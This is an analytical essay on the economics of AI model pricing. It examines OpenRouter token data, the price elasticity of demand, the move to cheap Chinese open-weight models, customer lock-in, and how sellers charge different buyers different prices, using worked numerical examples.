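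A task can become more expensive even as each token gets cheaper, because reasoning models and agents use far more tokens than a chatbot that answers at once. The buyer often decides how many tokens to use. GLM-5.3, for example, has several levels of reasoning effort, all at the same price per token. On Zhipu's own API, Artificial Analysis reports that a task takes 15 minutes at the low setting and 26.5 minutes at the maximum, where the model also scored better.

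Comparing two models by their main prices can be badly misleading, even when they use the same number of tokens. Zhipu charges 6% more than DeepSeek for new input and 11% more for output. Yet according to Artificial Analysis, a task costs $4.92 on GLM-5.3 at Zhipu's prices and $1.77 on V4 Pro at DeepSeek's. Cached input probably accounts for most of the gap, because Zhipu charges six times as much for it. The difference in prices alone makes the programming agent's request with 88,000 input tokens 2.7 times as expensive on GLM-5.3.

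In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst named Rolfes predicts that customers will move to paying for each completed task. The seller would then bear the cost of failed attempts. At a price of $1 per completed task and a cost of 20 cents per attempt, the seller would earn 67 cents per completed task with a model that succeeds 60% of the time and 78 cents with one that succeeds 90% of the time. A more reliable model would raise the seller's profit at the same price, until a rival with an equally reliable model charged less.

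## What router data show about buyers

Price lists don't show which models buyers choose, and sellers keep most usage records private. OpenRouter is the main exception, because it publishes how many tokens each model on its platform processes every day. Its 2026 figures show buyers moving in large numbers to cheap Chinese models while the average price of a token fell by more than 80%. These figures are easy to misread, although they look like strong evidence for Evans' view that tokens are becoming a commodity.

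### What OpenRouter records and what it misses

Researchers can see in OpenRouter's records when a customer made a request, which model and provider answered it, and how many tokens it used (Buteau, *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic*), but not the text. OpenRouter classifies a random sample of requests by use, such as programming, law or translation (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*).

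Most of the market never passes through a router. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter cannot count sales through model companies' own APIs or cloud providers, models that companies run on their own machines, or consumer apps.

Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter was earning $140 million a year in July 2026. If all of that came from the standard 5.5% fee, customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year through the platform. By comparison, Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter.

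OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that they are mostly app developers and disproportionately young companies, according to Demirer and colleagues. A router is most useful to people who want to compare models and change often. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it from Anthropic without paying the router's fee, and a large company can negotiate a discount there. OpenRouter's figures therefore probably overstate how readily the average buyer switches to something cheaper.

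### The market in 2025

In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic. It reports that OpenRouter then served over 5 million developers and processed more than a trillion tokens a day. By comparison, OpenAI's API averaged 8.6 trillion a day in October.

Programming was the largest use, accounting for more than half of all tokens, according to PaperAgent's summary of the study, *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs* (the title overstates the study's size tenfold). Role-play, in which the model acts as a character, dominated the use of open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found similar results in data they collected from OpenRouter's website, with nearly 50% of recent tokens going to programming and about 15% each to role-play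 and technology.

Estimates of open-weight models' share of traffic differ. PaperAgent puts it at about a third. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2025), reading the same study, puts it at a stable 22% to 25%, apart from a brief peak of 35% in mid-2025 that he attributes to Chinese models. Demirer and colleagues describe the share in one place as consistently below 30%, but in another as rising from 25% in January to 45% in August and returning to 25% in December. All three agree that closed models kept most of the traffic.

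Tunguz estimates that open-weight models are 10 to 100 times cheaper than closed ones, and concludes that despite this, the closed sellers had kept their pricing power for important work. OpenRouter's data at the end of 2025 were evidence against the idea that tokens are a commodity.

### The move to Chinese models in 2026

In the week to November 24, 2025, OpenRouter processed 7.18 trillion tokens, and only one of its nine most-used models was Chinese. In the week to November 22, 2026, it processed 210 trillion, and six of the top nine were Chinese, according to Yicai Global. According to Asplund, Chinese open-weight models grew from a small fraction of use to more than half in the months after March 2026.

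OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* gives these totals for the week to December 7, 2026:

| Model | Developer | Tokens (trillion) | Change from the week before |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek, China | 77.8 | −28% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 13.0 | −3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Zhipu, China | 12.6 | +9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | 9.8 | +46% |
| Hy4 flash | Tencent, China | 8.6 | −65% |
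| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, US | 7.4 | +3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 5.0 | +7% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax, China | 4.6 | −3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (free) | NVIDIA, US | 4.6 | +3% |
| GLM 5.3 | Zhipu, China | 3.7 | −16% |

The leading model lost about 30 trillion tokens in a week, more than the whole platform processed in a week in March. Swings that large suggest a few big applications account for much of the traffic, since millions of independent developers are unlikely to switch at once. So a single week's ranking is a poor guide to what most buyers prefer.

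News reports often add up the tokens of the top models by country, but these totals are not national shares because they leave out lower-ranked models. In the week to November 22, the six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion tokens, almost six times the 19 trillion processed by the three American ones. Together, the nine models accounted for 130 of the week's 210 trillion tokens. The other 80 trillion went to hundreds of lower-ranked models from many countries.

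| Week to November 22, 2026 | Tokens (trillion) | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Six Chinese models in the top nine | 111 | 53% |
| Three US models in the top nine | 19 | 9% |
| All other models | 80 | 38% |

Chinese models certainly had more than half of the traffic, but the American share could have been anywhere from 9% to 47%. Weekly changes in these totals are even less reliable, because when a model falls from ninth place to tenth, all its tokens drop out of its country's total.

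A Chinese model's tokens do not necessarily bring a Chinese company any revenue either, since hosts elsewhere can run the open-weight ones.

### Few tokens, much of the money

Buyers pay very different prices for different models, so a ranking by spending is very different from a ranking by tokens. On November 30, customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Yet OpenRouter's ranking by tokens for the thirty days to December 7 has no Google model in its top ten and only one from Anthropic. The tenth model processed 16.3 trillion tokens, so each Google model processed at most that many, a twentieth of the 326 trillion that DeepSeek's leading model processed.

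In an invented example, Heron is an expensive model for difficult work and Wren is a cheap one for everything else.

| Invented figures for one week | Heron | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (trillion) | 12 | 188 |
| Share of tokens | 6% | 94% |
| Average price per million tokens | $4.00 | $0.10 |
| Revenue ($ million) | 48.0 | 18.8 |
| Share of revenue | 72% | 28% |
| Serving cost per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.06 |
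| Gross profit ($ million) | 36.0 | 7.5 |
| Share of gross profit | 83% | 17% |

Wren would rank above Heron by tokens, with almost sixteen times as many, but Heron earns nearly five times as much gross profit. Even if Heron's customers moved half their tokens to Wren, Heron would still bring in more revenue than Wren.

Prices on OpenRouter vary enough that a small share of tokens could bring in more revenue than a large majority. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, collected daily data from early August and found that about 80% of tokens went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% to models priced at $5 or more. At these input prices, the expensive models would bring in at least $16.50 of the revenue from every 100 million tokens. The cheap models would bring in less than that if their average price was below about 21 cents per million. DeepSeek's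 V4 Flash, launched in April, cost 14 cents. This calculation leaves out caching and the higher price of output, so it shows only that the expensive models could plausibly earn more than the cheap ones.

Selland collected the data to test the business theorist Clayton Christensen's argument that market leaders eventually "overshoot" by offering more performance than most customers can use. Customers then stop paying for improvements and start choosing on price or convenience. The concentration of tokens in cheap models is consistent with overshooting, but it is equally consistent with buyers giving easy, repetitive work to cheap models and paying a great deal for help with the hard parts. Telling these apart would require knowing whether spending on the best models was shrinking, which token counts cannot show.

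Demirer and colleagues found that the prices people paid in late 2025 differed widely between uses. People doing search engine optimisation, or writing web pages to rank well in search results, paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while people translating text paid 17 cents. On average, programmers used more capable models than any other group. But most tokens came from models much less capable than the best available, as they do in 2026.

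### How strongly use responds to price

Sellers can still earn a lot at a low price if buyers respond by using far more. Price elasticity measures this response as the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises use by about 2% and spending by about 1%. At an elasticity of 1, spending stays the same, and below 1 it falls.

Commentators usually call this Jevons' paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed that steam engines that needed less coal for each task had led Britain to burn more coal overall, because people found so many more uses for steam power. Token sellers similarly hope that as the price per token falls, buyers will use so many more tokens that total spending rises.

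EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports figures that OpenRouter published in November 2026. Between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, customers' use of paid tokens rose 44-fold, their spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price fell 83%. The figures exclude free models, traffic from resellers and customers who use their own accounts with providers.

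Ordinary percentages work badly for changes this large, because a quantity can rise by thousands of percent but a price cannot fall by more than 100%. Economists use logarithms instead:

elasticity = ln(new quantity ÷ old quantity) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity ratio is 44, and the price ratio is 44 ÷ 7.6, or 5.8. The ratio of their logarithms is 3.78 ÷ 1.76, or about 2.2.

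The lower price did not cause all of the 44-fold rise in use, though it would be excellent news for sellers if it had. OpenRouter would have grown in 2026 even at constant prices, because models improved, programmers gave more work to agents and the platform became better known. Estimating the response to price requires subtracting that growth from the rise.

| Growth that would have happened at January's prices | Remaining growth, due to lower prices | Elasticity |
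|---|---|---|
| None | 44-fold | 2.2 |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 1.5 |
| 7.6-fold | 5.8-fold | 1.0 |
| 18-fold | 2.4-fold | 0.5 |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose about 18-fold between December 2024 and November 2025, from 0.4 to 7.18 trillion tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price of the tokens people used was fairly stable over 2025. Growing 18-fold from a larger base is harder, so the true figure for 2026 may be lower. Still, the same data fit both an elasticity of 0.5, at which price cuts reduce total spending, and one of 2.2, at which they greatly increase it.

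OpenRouter's own elasticity measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third, and to 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to November 16. Paul Kedrosky, an investor who writes about the economics of AI, took this as a sign that the Jevons effect was running out. His *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) describes the elasticity as falling "ever closer to zero", which is wrong by OpenRouter's figures. The elasticity is approaching one, and the growth in spending is approaching zero. At an elasticity of zero, buyers would not have used any more tokens when the price fell, and their spending would have dropped sharply.

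The fall from 5.5 to 1.2 may not mean that buyers became less responsive. Suppose use grows 40% a quarter for reasons unrelated to price. If the price falls by 6% in that quarter, the formula gives an elasticity of 5.4. If it falls by 25%, the formula gives 1.2, even though buyers ignored the price in both cases. Something like this may have happened in 2026, since EconoTimes reports that use and spending rose at more similar rates earlier in the year. The high reading in spring could largely reflect strong growth and a nearly stable price.

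### Falling averages without price cuts

The 83% fall also doesn't measure how much sellers cut their prices, because the average price of a token depends on which models people use as well as on what each model costs. If most new use goes to cheap models, the average falls even if no seller changes its prices.

Suppose buyers used Heron and Wren equally in January, and by November their use had grown to the figures in the earlier table. Heron still costs $4.00 and Wren 10 cents.

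| Invented figures | January | November |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's tokens (trillion) | 10 | 12 |
| Wren's tokens (trillion) | 10 | 188 |
| All tokens (trillion) | 20 | 200 |
| Total spending ($ million) | 41.0 | 66.8 |
| Average price per million tokens | $2.05 | $0.33 |

The average price fell by 84%, almost exactly as much as on OpenRouter. The formula gives an elasticity of 1.3, although no individual price changed, so buyers cannot have been responding to a price cut. Heron's revenue rose by 20% despite the fall in the average price.

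List prices on OpenRouter suggest that this shift in the mix of models is a large part of the explanation. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) tracked the prices of 421 paid models daily from August 22 to November 19 and found that 76% of them never changed. Of the 732 changes it counted, 97% were to open-weight models, and only 6% of closed models changed price. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted 129 cuts and 123 increases that month, and about half of all changes returned a model to a price it had had in the previous 30 days. This looks more like hosts adjusting prices up and down than a general collapse in prices.

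These counts weight every model equally, but OpenRouter's traffic is very concentrated. One DeepSeek model processed 65 of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22. Cutting that model's price alone would move the average far more than hundreds of changes to models that hardly anyone uses. Greater use of the cache would also lower the average without any change in list prices. Without spending figures for each model, nobody outside OpenRouter can separate these causes exactly.

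In 2025, the price of a given level of ability fell steeply, but buyers kept moving up to better models, so they paid about as much per token as before. whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible* even finds that the average price paid rose during the year, and argues that tokens from different models are different goods. In 2026, most of the growth came instead from people using cheap models, perhaps because those models had become good enough for work that agents do in bulk.

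### Growing use with flat spending

In the latest four weeks that OpenRouter reported, customers used 39% more paid tokens than in the four weeks before, while growth in spending rounded to zero. The average price per token must therefore have fallen by about 28%. The effect on sellers' profits depends on their costs. Suppose a seller first sells 100 million tokens at $1 per million, and each million costs 50 cents to serve.

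| Invented figures | First four weeks | Next four weeks, same unit cost | Next four weeks, unit cost down 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (million) | 100 | 139 | 139 |
| Price per million | $1.00 | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Revenue | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Serving cost per million | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.36 |
| Total serving cost | $50.00 | $69.50 | $50.00 |
| Gross profit | $50.00 | $30.50 | $50.00 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 31% | 50% |

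If the cost per token stays the same, the seller processes 39% more tokens for the same revenue and loses 39% of its gross profit. If the cost falls as fast as the price, gross profit does not change, so the extra use contributes nothing towards training the next model.

A period of flat spending can do far more damage to the cheapest sellers than to the most expensive ones, because the cheapest start with lower margins. With an 85% margin, like Anthropic's after serving costs in the first half of 2026, the same change at a constant unit cost would reduce gross profit by only 7%. A host with a 20% margin would go from a profit of $20 on $100 of revenue to a loss of $11.

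A 28% fall in costs over four weeks is possible for a while, especially for new models. SemiAnalysis recorded software gains of between 21% and 81% over one or two months for most of the models it tested. Across the whole platform, such a fall is even likely, because a shift from large models to small ones lowers the average cost along with the average price. But a seller whose customers leave for a cheaper model loses revenue, whatever happens to the platform average.

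Four weeks is also a very short time. In an earlier EconoTimes report, use rose 79% from October to November and the average price fell 39%, which implies that spending grew 9%.

### Buyers outside OpenRouter

Other records suggest that prices have fallen less for large companies. YipitData, which tracks software spending, reported in June 2026 that it had seen no meaningful change since the start of the year in the prices companies paid for models through cloud providers. These customers were moving more of their tokens to high-end models. When YipitData combined its cloud data with OpenRouter's, the average price had fallen by only 6% so far in 2026, compared with 39% in the second half of 2025. On OpenRouter alone, it fell by 44% in the second half of 2025. The 44% drop fits poorly with the stable prices that Demirer and colleagues report for 2025, perhaps because they calculated averages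 from list prices and could not see discounts for cached input.

YipitData's report predates the steepest falls on OpenRouter, so companies may have changed their habits since, and there are some signs that they have. In September, Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, showing that American businesses were paying much less per token. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, finds that Ramp's customers used 11.1 times as many tokens and spent 4.7 times as much. He puts the fall in price at 43%, but dividing spending by tokens gives 58%, so he presumably measured the price differently.

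Either way, spending by Ramp's customers rose strongly. Tunguz also notes that Anthropic's sales rose 13.6-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Flat spending on OpenRouter in the autumn is therefore weak evidence that the whole market has stopped growing. However, Anthropic's latest figures end in September, before the stagnation on OpenRouter began.

According to CFi.CN's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), OpenRouter's own analysis found a similar divide among its customers. When prices fall, large enterprises tend to keep the savings, while growing companies whose products are built around AI use more tokens. For example, a bank that already summarises every customer complaint doesn't need more summaries when they become cheaper, but a start-up selling a programming agent can let the agent try more solutions and offer customers a better product.

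If large companies would use about the same number of tokens at half the price, halving their price would roughly halve the seller's revenue from them. Sellers would make such a cut only if they feared losing these customers to a rival.

### Winning customers from rivals

A seller that cuts prices cares more about its own sales than about total market demand, and its sales can rise because it takes customers from competitors. OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 illustrate the difference. OpenRouter's August post *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use before and during a temporary discount on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold. Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not discount, rose by 11%.

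Fortune reported in September that OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80%. If the discount in OpenRouter's comparison was also 80%, spending on Luna rose 2.8-fold and its price elasticity was about 1.6. But while Terra and Luna together went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on the platform, OpenRouter attributes most of that increase to share taken from rival developers. If those rivals had cut their prices too, OpenAI would have gained much less and all of them would have earned less per token.

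The comparison is better evidence than the yearly totals because the price changed on a known date and the undiscounted Sol model is a rough control. Its weakness is that buyers treat a temporary discount differently from a permanent one. Some will have brought forward work they would have done later anyway, and others will have tried the models only while they were cheap.

Demirer and colleagues looked for a cleaner measure. The main obstacle is that prices and use affect each other. A host may cut its price because few people are using it, or a popular new model may arrive with both a high price and heavy use, and either would distort a simple comparison. The study's most credible estimate therefore compares different hosts of the same model from day to day, so differences in model quality cannot explain why one host gains customers when its price falls. The researchers acknowledge that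 they could not remove the problem completely.

The researchers found a price elasticity just above one. Some of the customers that a cheaper host gains come from other hosts of the same model, so total token use must respond less to price than that. They conclude that lower prices are unlikely to increase total spending on tokens, at least in the short run.

An elasticity this low between sellers of the same model is very strange, because in Bertrand's theory a host that undercuts its rivals by a cent wins every customer. If a host with an elasticity of 1.1, revenue of $100 and serving costs of $50 cuts its price by 10%, it sells about 12% more. Revenue rises to $101 and serving costs rise to $56, so gross profit falls from $50 to $45. The host therefore has no reason to undercut its rivals.

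A textbook rule makes the same point more generally. If a seller chooses the price that earns it the most, then

gross margin = 1 ÷ elasticity

An elasticity of 1.1 implies a gross margin of 91%. Hosts of open-weight models seem to earn much less. Erdil's calculations put Fireworks' gross margin below 50%, which by the same rule would imply an elasticity of more than 2. The two elasticities probably differ because many buyers do not notice a price change for days or weeks, but eventually leave a host that stays expensive. Estimates based on day-to-day changes would miss most of this delayed response. They would also miss new products that people build a year later because tokens have become cheap, and a Jevons effect would have to come from those products.

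### How often buyers switch

Demirer and colleagues also had data from Microsoft's cloud on how individual firms used models between July 2023 and June 2025. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to about 50% over that period. But most firms that used several models still sent over 90% of their tokens to one. The researchers think these firms were trying out alternatives rather than permanently dividing their work between models. Their paper supersedes an earlier analysis by Fradkin alone.

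These figures probably understate switching between companies' models, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones Microsoft offered at the time. A firm that used GPT-4o through Microsoft and Claude through Amazon would appear to use a single model. Three of the four researchers also worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models, though that seems unlikely to have affected this result.

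OpenRouter's rankings change quickly. The ten most-used models of December 2025 had about 60% of the traffic, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the platform at some point that year. But a change of leader does not always mean that buyers have left one company for another. A new version of Anthropic's Sonnet model took most of its traffic from earlier versions of Sonnet and hardly affected other companies' models. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew quickly without an immediate drop in the use of other models, so they seem to have attracted new work at first.

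Aubakirova and Midha add that people who adopt a new model for something no earlier model could do tend to stay with it. Both findings can be true, because buyers may keep the model that first solved their problem until a clearly better one appears, and new models have been appearing every few months.

Many buyers in 2025 also passed up large savings. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and their other estimates range from 85% to 91%. Suppose closed models cost $1 per million tokens and account for 75% of tokens, while open-weight models cost 13 cents per million and account for the rest. If buyers moved half of their closed-model tokens to open-weight models, they would cut their total bill by 42%.

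Nagle and Yue studied the role of open-weight models at the same time as Demirer and colleagues, who offer two explanations for why more buyers did not switch. The index may miss real differences between models, in which case closed models may be worth their higher price. Or buyers may undervalue open-weight models because of weaker brands, privacy worries or a lack of customer support.

If buyers pay a premium for closed models mainly because they mistrust the alternatives, that premium should shrink as they gain experience with them. On OpenRouter, the rapid shift to Chinese models in 2026 suggests that many developers have lost any reluctance they had. The companies in YipitData's cloud records also had a wide choice of models, and in the first half of 2026 they were buying more of the expensive ones.

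## How sellers try to keep prices above cost

The companies in YipitData's records could have paid less per token but chose not to. To keep customers like these, a seller can stay ahead of its rivals, make its products harder to leave, or offer discounts only to buyers who would otherwise go elsewhere. It can also widen its margin by cutting costs, and reach more buyers by selling through cloud providers.

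### Staying ahead of cheaper models

A company can charge more for a better model only until a cheaper one matches it. The company can keep its prices higher by releasing an even better model before that happens, but then it has to keep paying for training.

A lead can be very short. On September 17, 2026, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most powerful model (*Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). Five weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscored GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot promised to publish the weights on November 4, which would let other companies sell the model too. That month OpenAI was already selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A single index is limited evidence that two models are equally good, since models with similar scores can differ in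 how reliably they finish long tasks.

*Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) calculates how large a lead in success rate a model needs to justify a higher price. Rolfes assumes that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeds in 90% of attempts at a typical agent task and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in 75%, and that each failed attempt adds $17 to the cost. On these assumptions, a completed task costs $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark, although each attempt with Muse Spark costs only about a fifth as much. The two would cost the same if Muse Spark succeeded 87.6% of the time, so a lead of less than 2.4 percentage points would not justify Opus's higher price.

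Open-weight models can also hold prices down without winning many customers. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that they limit what closed sellers can charge, because any buyer could switch if the price gap grew too large. In October, Meta released a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of a second model, Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can afford to give models away.

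If progress slowed, a company would save much of its research budget but lose much of the premium it charges for a better model. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect that sellers will eventually stop needing such large training runs, and that rivals' models will by then be almost interchangeable. Nobody can yet calculate whether the savings would outweigh the lost premium. Narayanan and Kapur consider it highly implausible that one company will escape this by using AI to improve its own AI until nobody can catch up. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing as showing that its strategy depends on something close to that.

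### Selling finished work

A customer who buys tokens through an API can often change models by editing a setting. It is harder to replace a product such as Claude Code once a company has connected it to its files, written instructions for it and trained staff to use it. The cost of switching limits how much more the current seller can charge than an equally good rival:

highest extra price per year = cost of switching ÷ years the buyer expects to benefit

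Suppose a rival's product costs $1 million a year, and switching to it would cost $300,000 in retraining, testing and reconnecting systems. A buyer who expects to keep the new product for three years will switch only if that saves more than $100,000 a year, so the current seller can charge up to 10% more than the rival. If switching cost $3,000, as it might through an API, the seller could charge only 0.1% more.

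This extra income is not all profit. The rival can offer $300,000 of free usage to cover the move. Sellers that expect customers to be stuck later will also compete harder to sign them up, spending some of the future profit on early discounts.

Narayanan and Kapur think model companies have little choice but to try to keep prices above cost. They argue that API access fits the conditions for Bertrand competition unusually well. At least three companies make similar models, public tests let buyers compare them, the sellers have similar costs, and any of them can serve customers almost anywhere. They expect the price of a token to approach its production cost once the capacity shortage ends. Business software companies, by contrast, have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, because another copy costs almost nothing to make, customers find it hard to leave, and the product stays useful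 for years.

Narayanan and Kapur use cloud computing as their example of an infrastructure business that became more like software. Cloud providers added services that customers could not easily move, charged for taking data out and signed customers to spending commitments. They expect model companies to follow by selling products, then systems that hold knowledge of a customer's business, and eventually "digital workers" that do a whole job. Evans also expects tokens to become cheap, but thinks other companies will make most of the profit from products. Evans disagrees with Narayanan and Kapur about whether OpenAI and Anthropic can earn that profit.

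Narayanan and Kapur also argue that large volumes could not make up for thin margins. They calculate that AI companies would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment over five years at a net margin of 5%. This calculation counts the investment twice. Companies subtract depreciation, or the rent they pay for servers, before calculating net profit, so revenue that produces any net profit is already paying back the investment. A 5% margin could still give investors a poor return, but recovering their money would take far less revenue than Narayanan and Kapur suggest.

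Their account of how sellers could hold on to customers is more careful, and includes reasons each method might fail.

| Method | How it keeps customers | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored context | The product accumulates documents, past conversations and working procedures | Much of a company's data already sits in other firms' software, such as Salesforce and SAP |
| Marketplaces | Add-ons from other developers make the product more useful | OpenAI's store for custom chatbots failed, and Claude's plugins are still too limited |
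| Contracts | Customers commit to spending for several years or pay in advance | Large buyers can insist on the right to move, and regulators can easily see the terms |
| Bundling | The customer gets AI with software it already pays for | Microsoft and Google can do this far more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic |

Habit can also keep customers from switching. OpenAI brought back an older model, GPT-4o, after users attached to its manner protested its removal. Buyers may also stay with a seller they trust, much as they do with a lawyer, because some work, such as advice or writing, is hard to judge even after they receive it.

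#### What a retention figure of 900% means

Anthropic's customers have been spending more. Sacra puts its net revenue retention at about 900%. This is usually what a company's customers from a year ago spend now, divided by what they spent then, with those who left counted as zero. For most software companies, 120% would be a good result. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, so if the retention figure covers a similar period, customers it already had a year earlier supplied about 70% of its revenue.

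That is strong evidence that customers found more uses for Claude, but much weaker evidence that they would find it hard to leave. If ten customers spend $100 each, five leave, and each of the others raises its spending to $1,800, retention is 900% even though half the customers left. The share of last year's revenue that Anthropic lost to departures and cutbacks would be a better measure of switching, but it can't be calculated from the 900% figure.

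Spellbook, which sells contract software to lawyers, is an example of how a customer can leave a model supplier. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced 12 legal tools for Claude, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) described as an attempt to become a major direct provider of legal technology. Spellbook later moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. It had prepared for such a change, since its *Get Claude for Law* advertises access to Claude, GPT-5 and other models without a commitment to any of them. But OpenAI now offers law firms its own product, Astra for Law, so Spellbook is still buying from a competitor.

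*Did Anthropic Just Lose Its Biggest Customer?* (Schmalbach, 2026) quotes the co-founder of Cursor, a programming tool, calling it Anthropic's largest customer in January 2025. A month later, Anthropic launched a competing tool, Claude Code. Cursor later built its own programming model, Composer 2, from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, so it did not have to train one from scratch. Its users could also change models without leaving Cursor.

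Suppliers can end the relationship too. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor's owner in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI proposed November 12 as the date to withdraw its models from Cursor, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026). Political pressure may also limit buyers' alternatives. Cursor told two committees of the US Congress that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Faisal's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026). If many American companies did the same, closed sellers would face less competition from cheap models, though American open-weight models would remain.

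These cases do not contradict the 900%, because a few customers can leave while the rest multiply their spending. Spellbook and Cursor can also switch more easily than most customers, because their engineers work with models every day and they control the product their users see. A bank whose staff use Claude directly would probably find switching harder, though employers can still decide to do it. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) reports that both companies want to rely less on outside AI. Both make competing products, which gives them a reason to switch that most buyers don't have.

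A model company that moves into products can lose some of its API business. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may compete "from time to time" with companies that build applications, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) describes Anthropic's industry tools as a threat to customers that use Claude in their own tools. These customers now have a reason to keep a second supplier ready, which makes the API market more competitive.

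If the strategy succeeds, buyers bear the risk. Narayanan and Kapur warn that a digital worker used by every team would accumulate much of a company's knowledge, and the company might be unable to replace it. They want governments to set rules on moving data between products and disclosing the cost of switching before customers become dependent. They think competition authorities in the US and Britain have concentrated too much on chips, data centres and models. Open standards would help buyers in the meantime. Anthropic's own Model Context Protocol gives software a common way to connect to AI systems, so customers should be able to reuse many of their connections with another company's model.

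### Charging different buyers different prices

A seller that charges everyone the same price loses buyers who would have paid a little less and undercharges those who would have paid more. Subscriptions are one way to avoid this. A Claude Pro subscriber who sends ten requests like the lawyer's each month pays $2 for each, about ten times the API price. If the allowance covered 300 such requests, a heavy user would pay less than 7 cents for each. Many people accept the higher price per request in return for a predictable bill.

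Batch discounts attract customers who can wait for results. Suppose a seller's servers cost $100 a day and are busy half the time with ordinary requests that bring in $150. Filling half of the idle time with batch work at half price adds $37.50 in revenue for little more than the cost of electricity. The discount becomes a problem only if too much ordinary work moves to the cheaper rate. If half of it moved, the seller would lose $37.50 in ordinary revenue, which would cancel the gain.

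Large companies negotiate discounts, but The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic is firm in negotiations once these customers have used up the tokens they bought. A seller can do that only if it expects most customers to stay. The same report describes OpenAI as more flexible, which gives customers an alternative.

#### How two speeds can raise profit

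Selling a fast and a slow version makes buyers reveal how much they care about speed. Suppose Ana would pay $10 for a fast answer and $4 for a slow one, while Ben would pay $5 for a fast answer and $4 for a slow one. A fast answer costs $3 to produce and a slow one costs $1.

| What the seller offers | Who buys | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow only, at $4 | Ana and Ben | $6 |
| Fast only, at $5 | Ana and Ben | $4 |
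| Fast only, at $10 | Ana | $7 |
| Fast at $10 and slow at $4 | Ana buys fast, Ben buys slow | $10 |

McDougall and Sankaralingam build a much fuller version of this example. Their buyers differ in how much they will pay, how many tasks they have and how impatient they are. The value of a task to a buyer is

value = w × input^α × output^β × (longest acceptable wait − actual wait)^γ

where input and output are numbers of tokens, w is how much the buyer will pay for a given quality of service, and γ measures impatience. The exponents α and β set how much extra tokens add to the value. The seller runs Llama 3 70B on servers with eight chips each. It rents H100s for the slow service at $18.32 an hour and B200s for the fast one at $30.32.

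The gain of 26% to 66% comes from one set of these assumptions, with profit in arbitrary units.

| Longest acceptable wait | Profit with the best single speed | Profit with two speeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4,978 | 3,986 | −20% |
| 30 seconds | 5,540 | 6,986 | +26% |
| 50 seconds | 6,521 | 8,922 | +37% |
| 80 seconds | 7,503 | 11,427 | +52% |
| 100 seconds | 7,729 | 12,817 | +66% |

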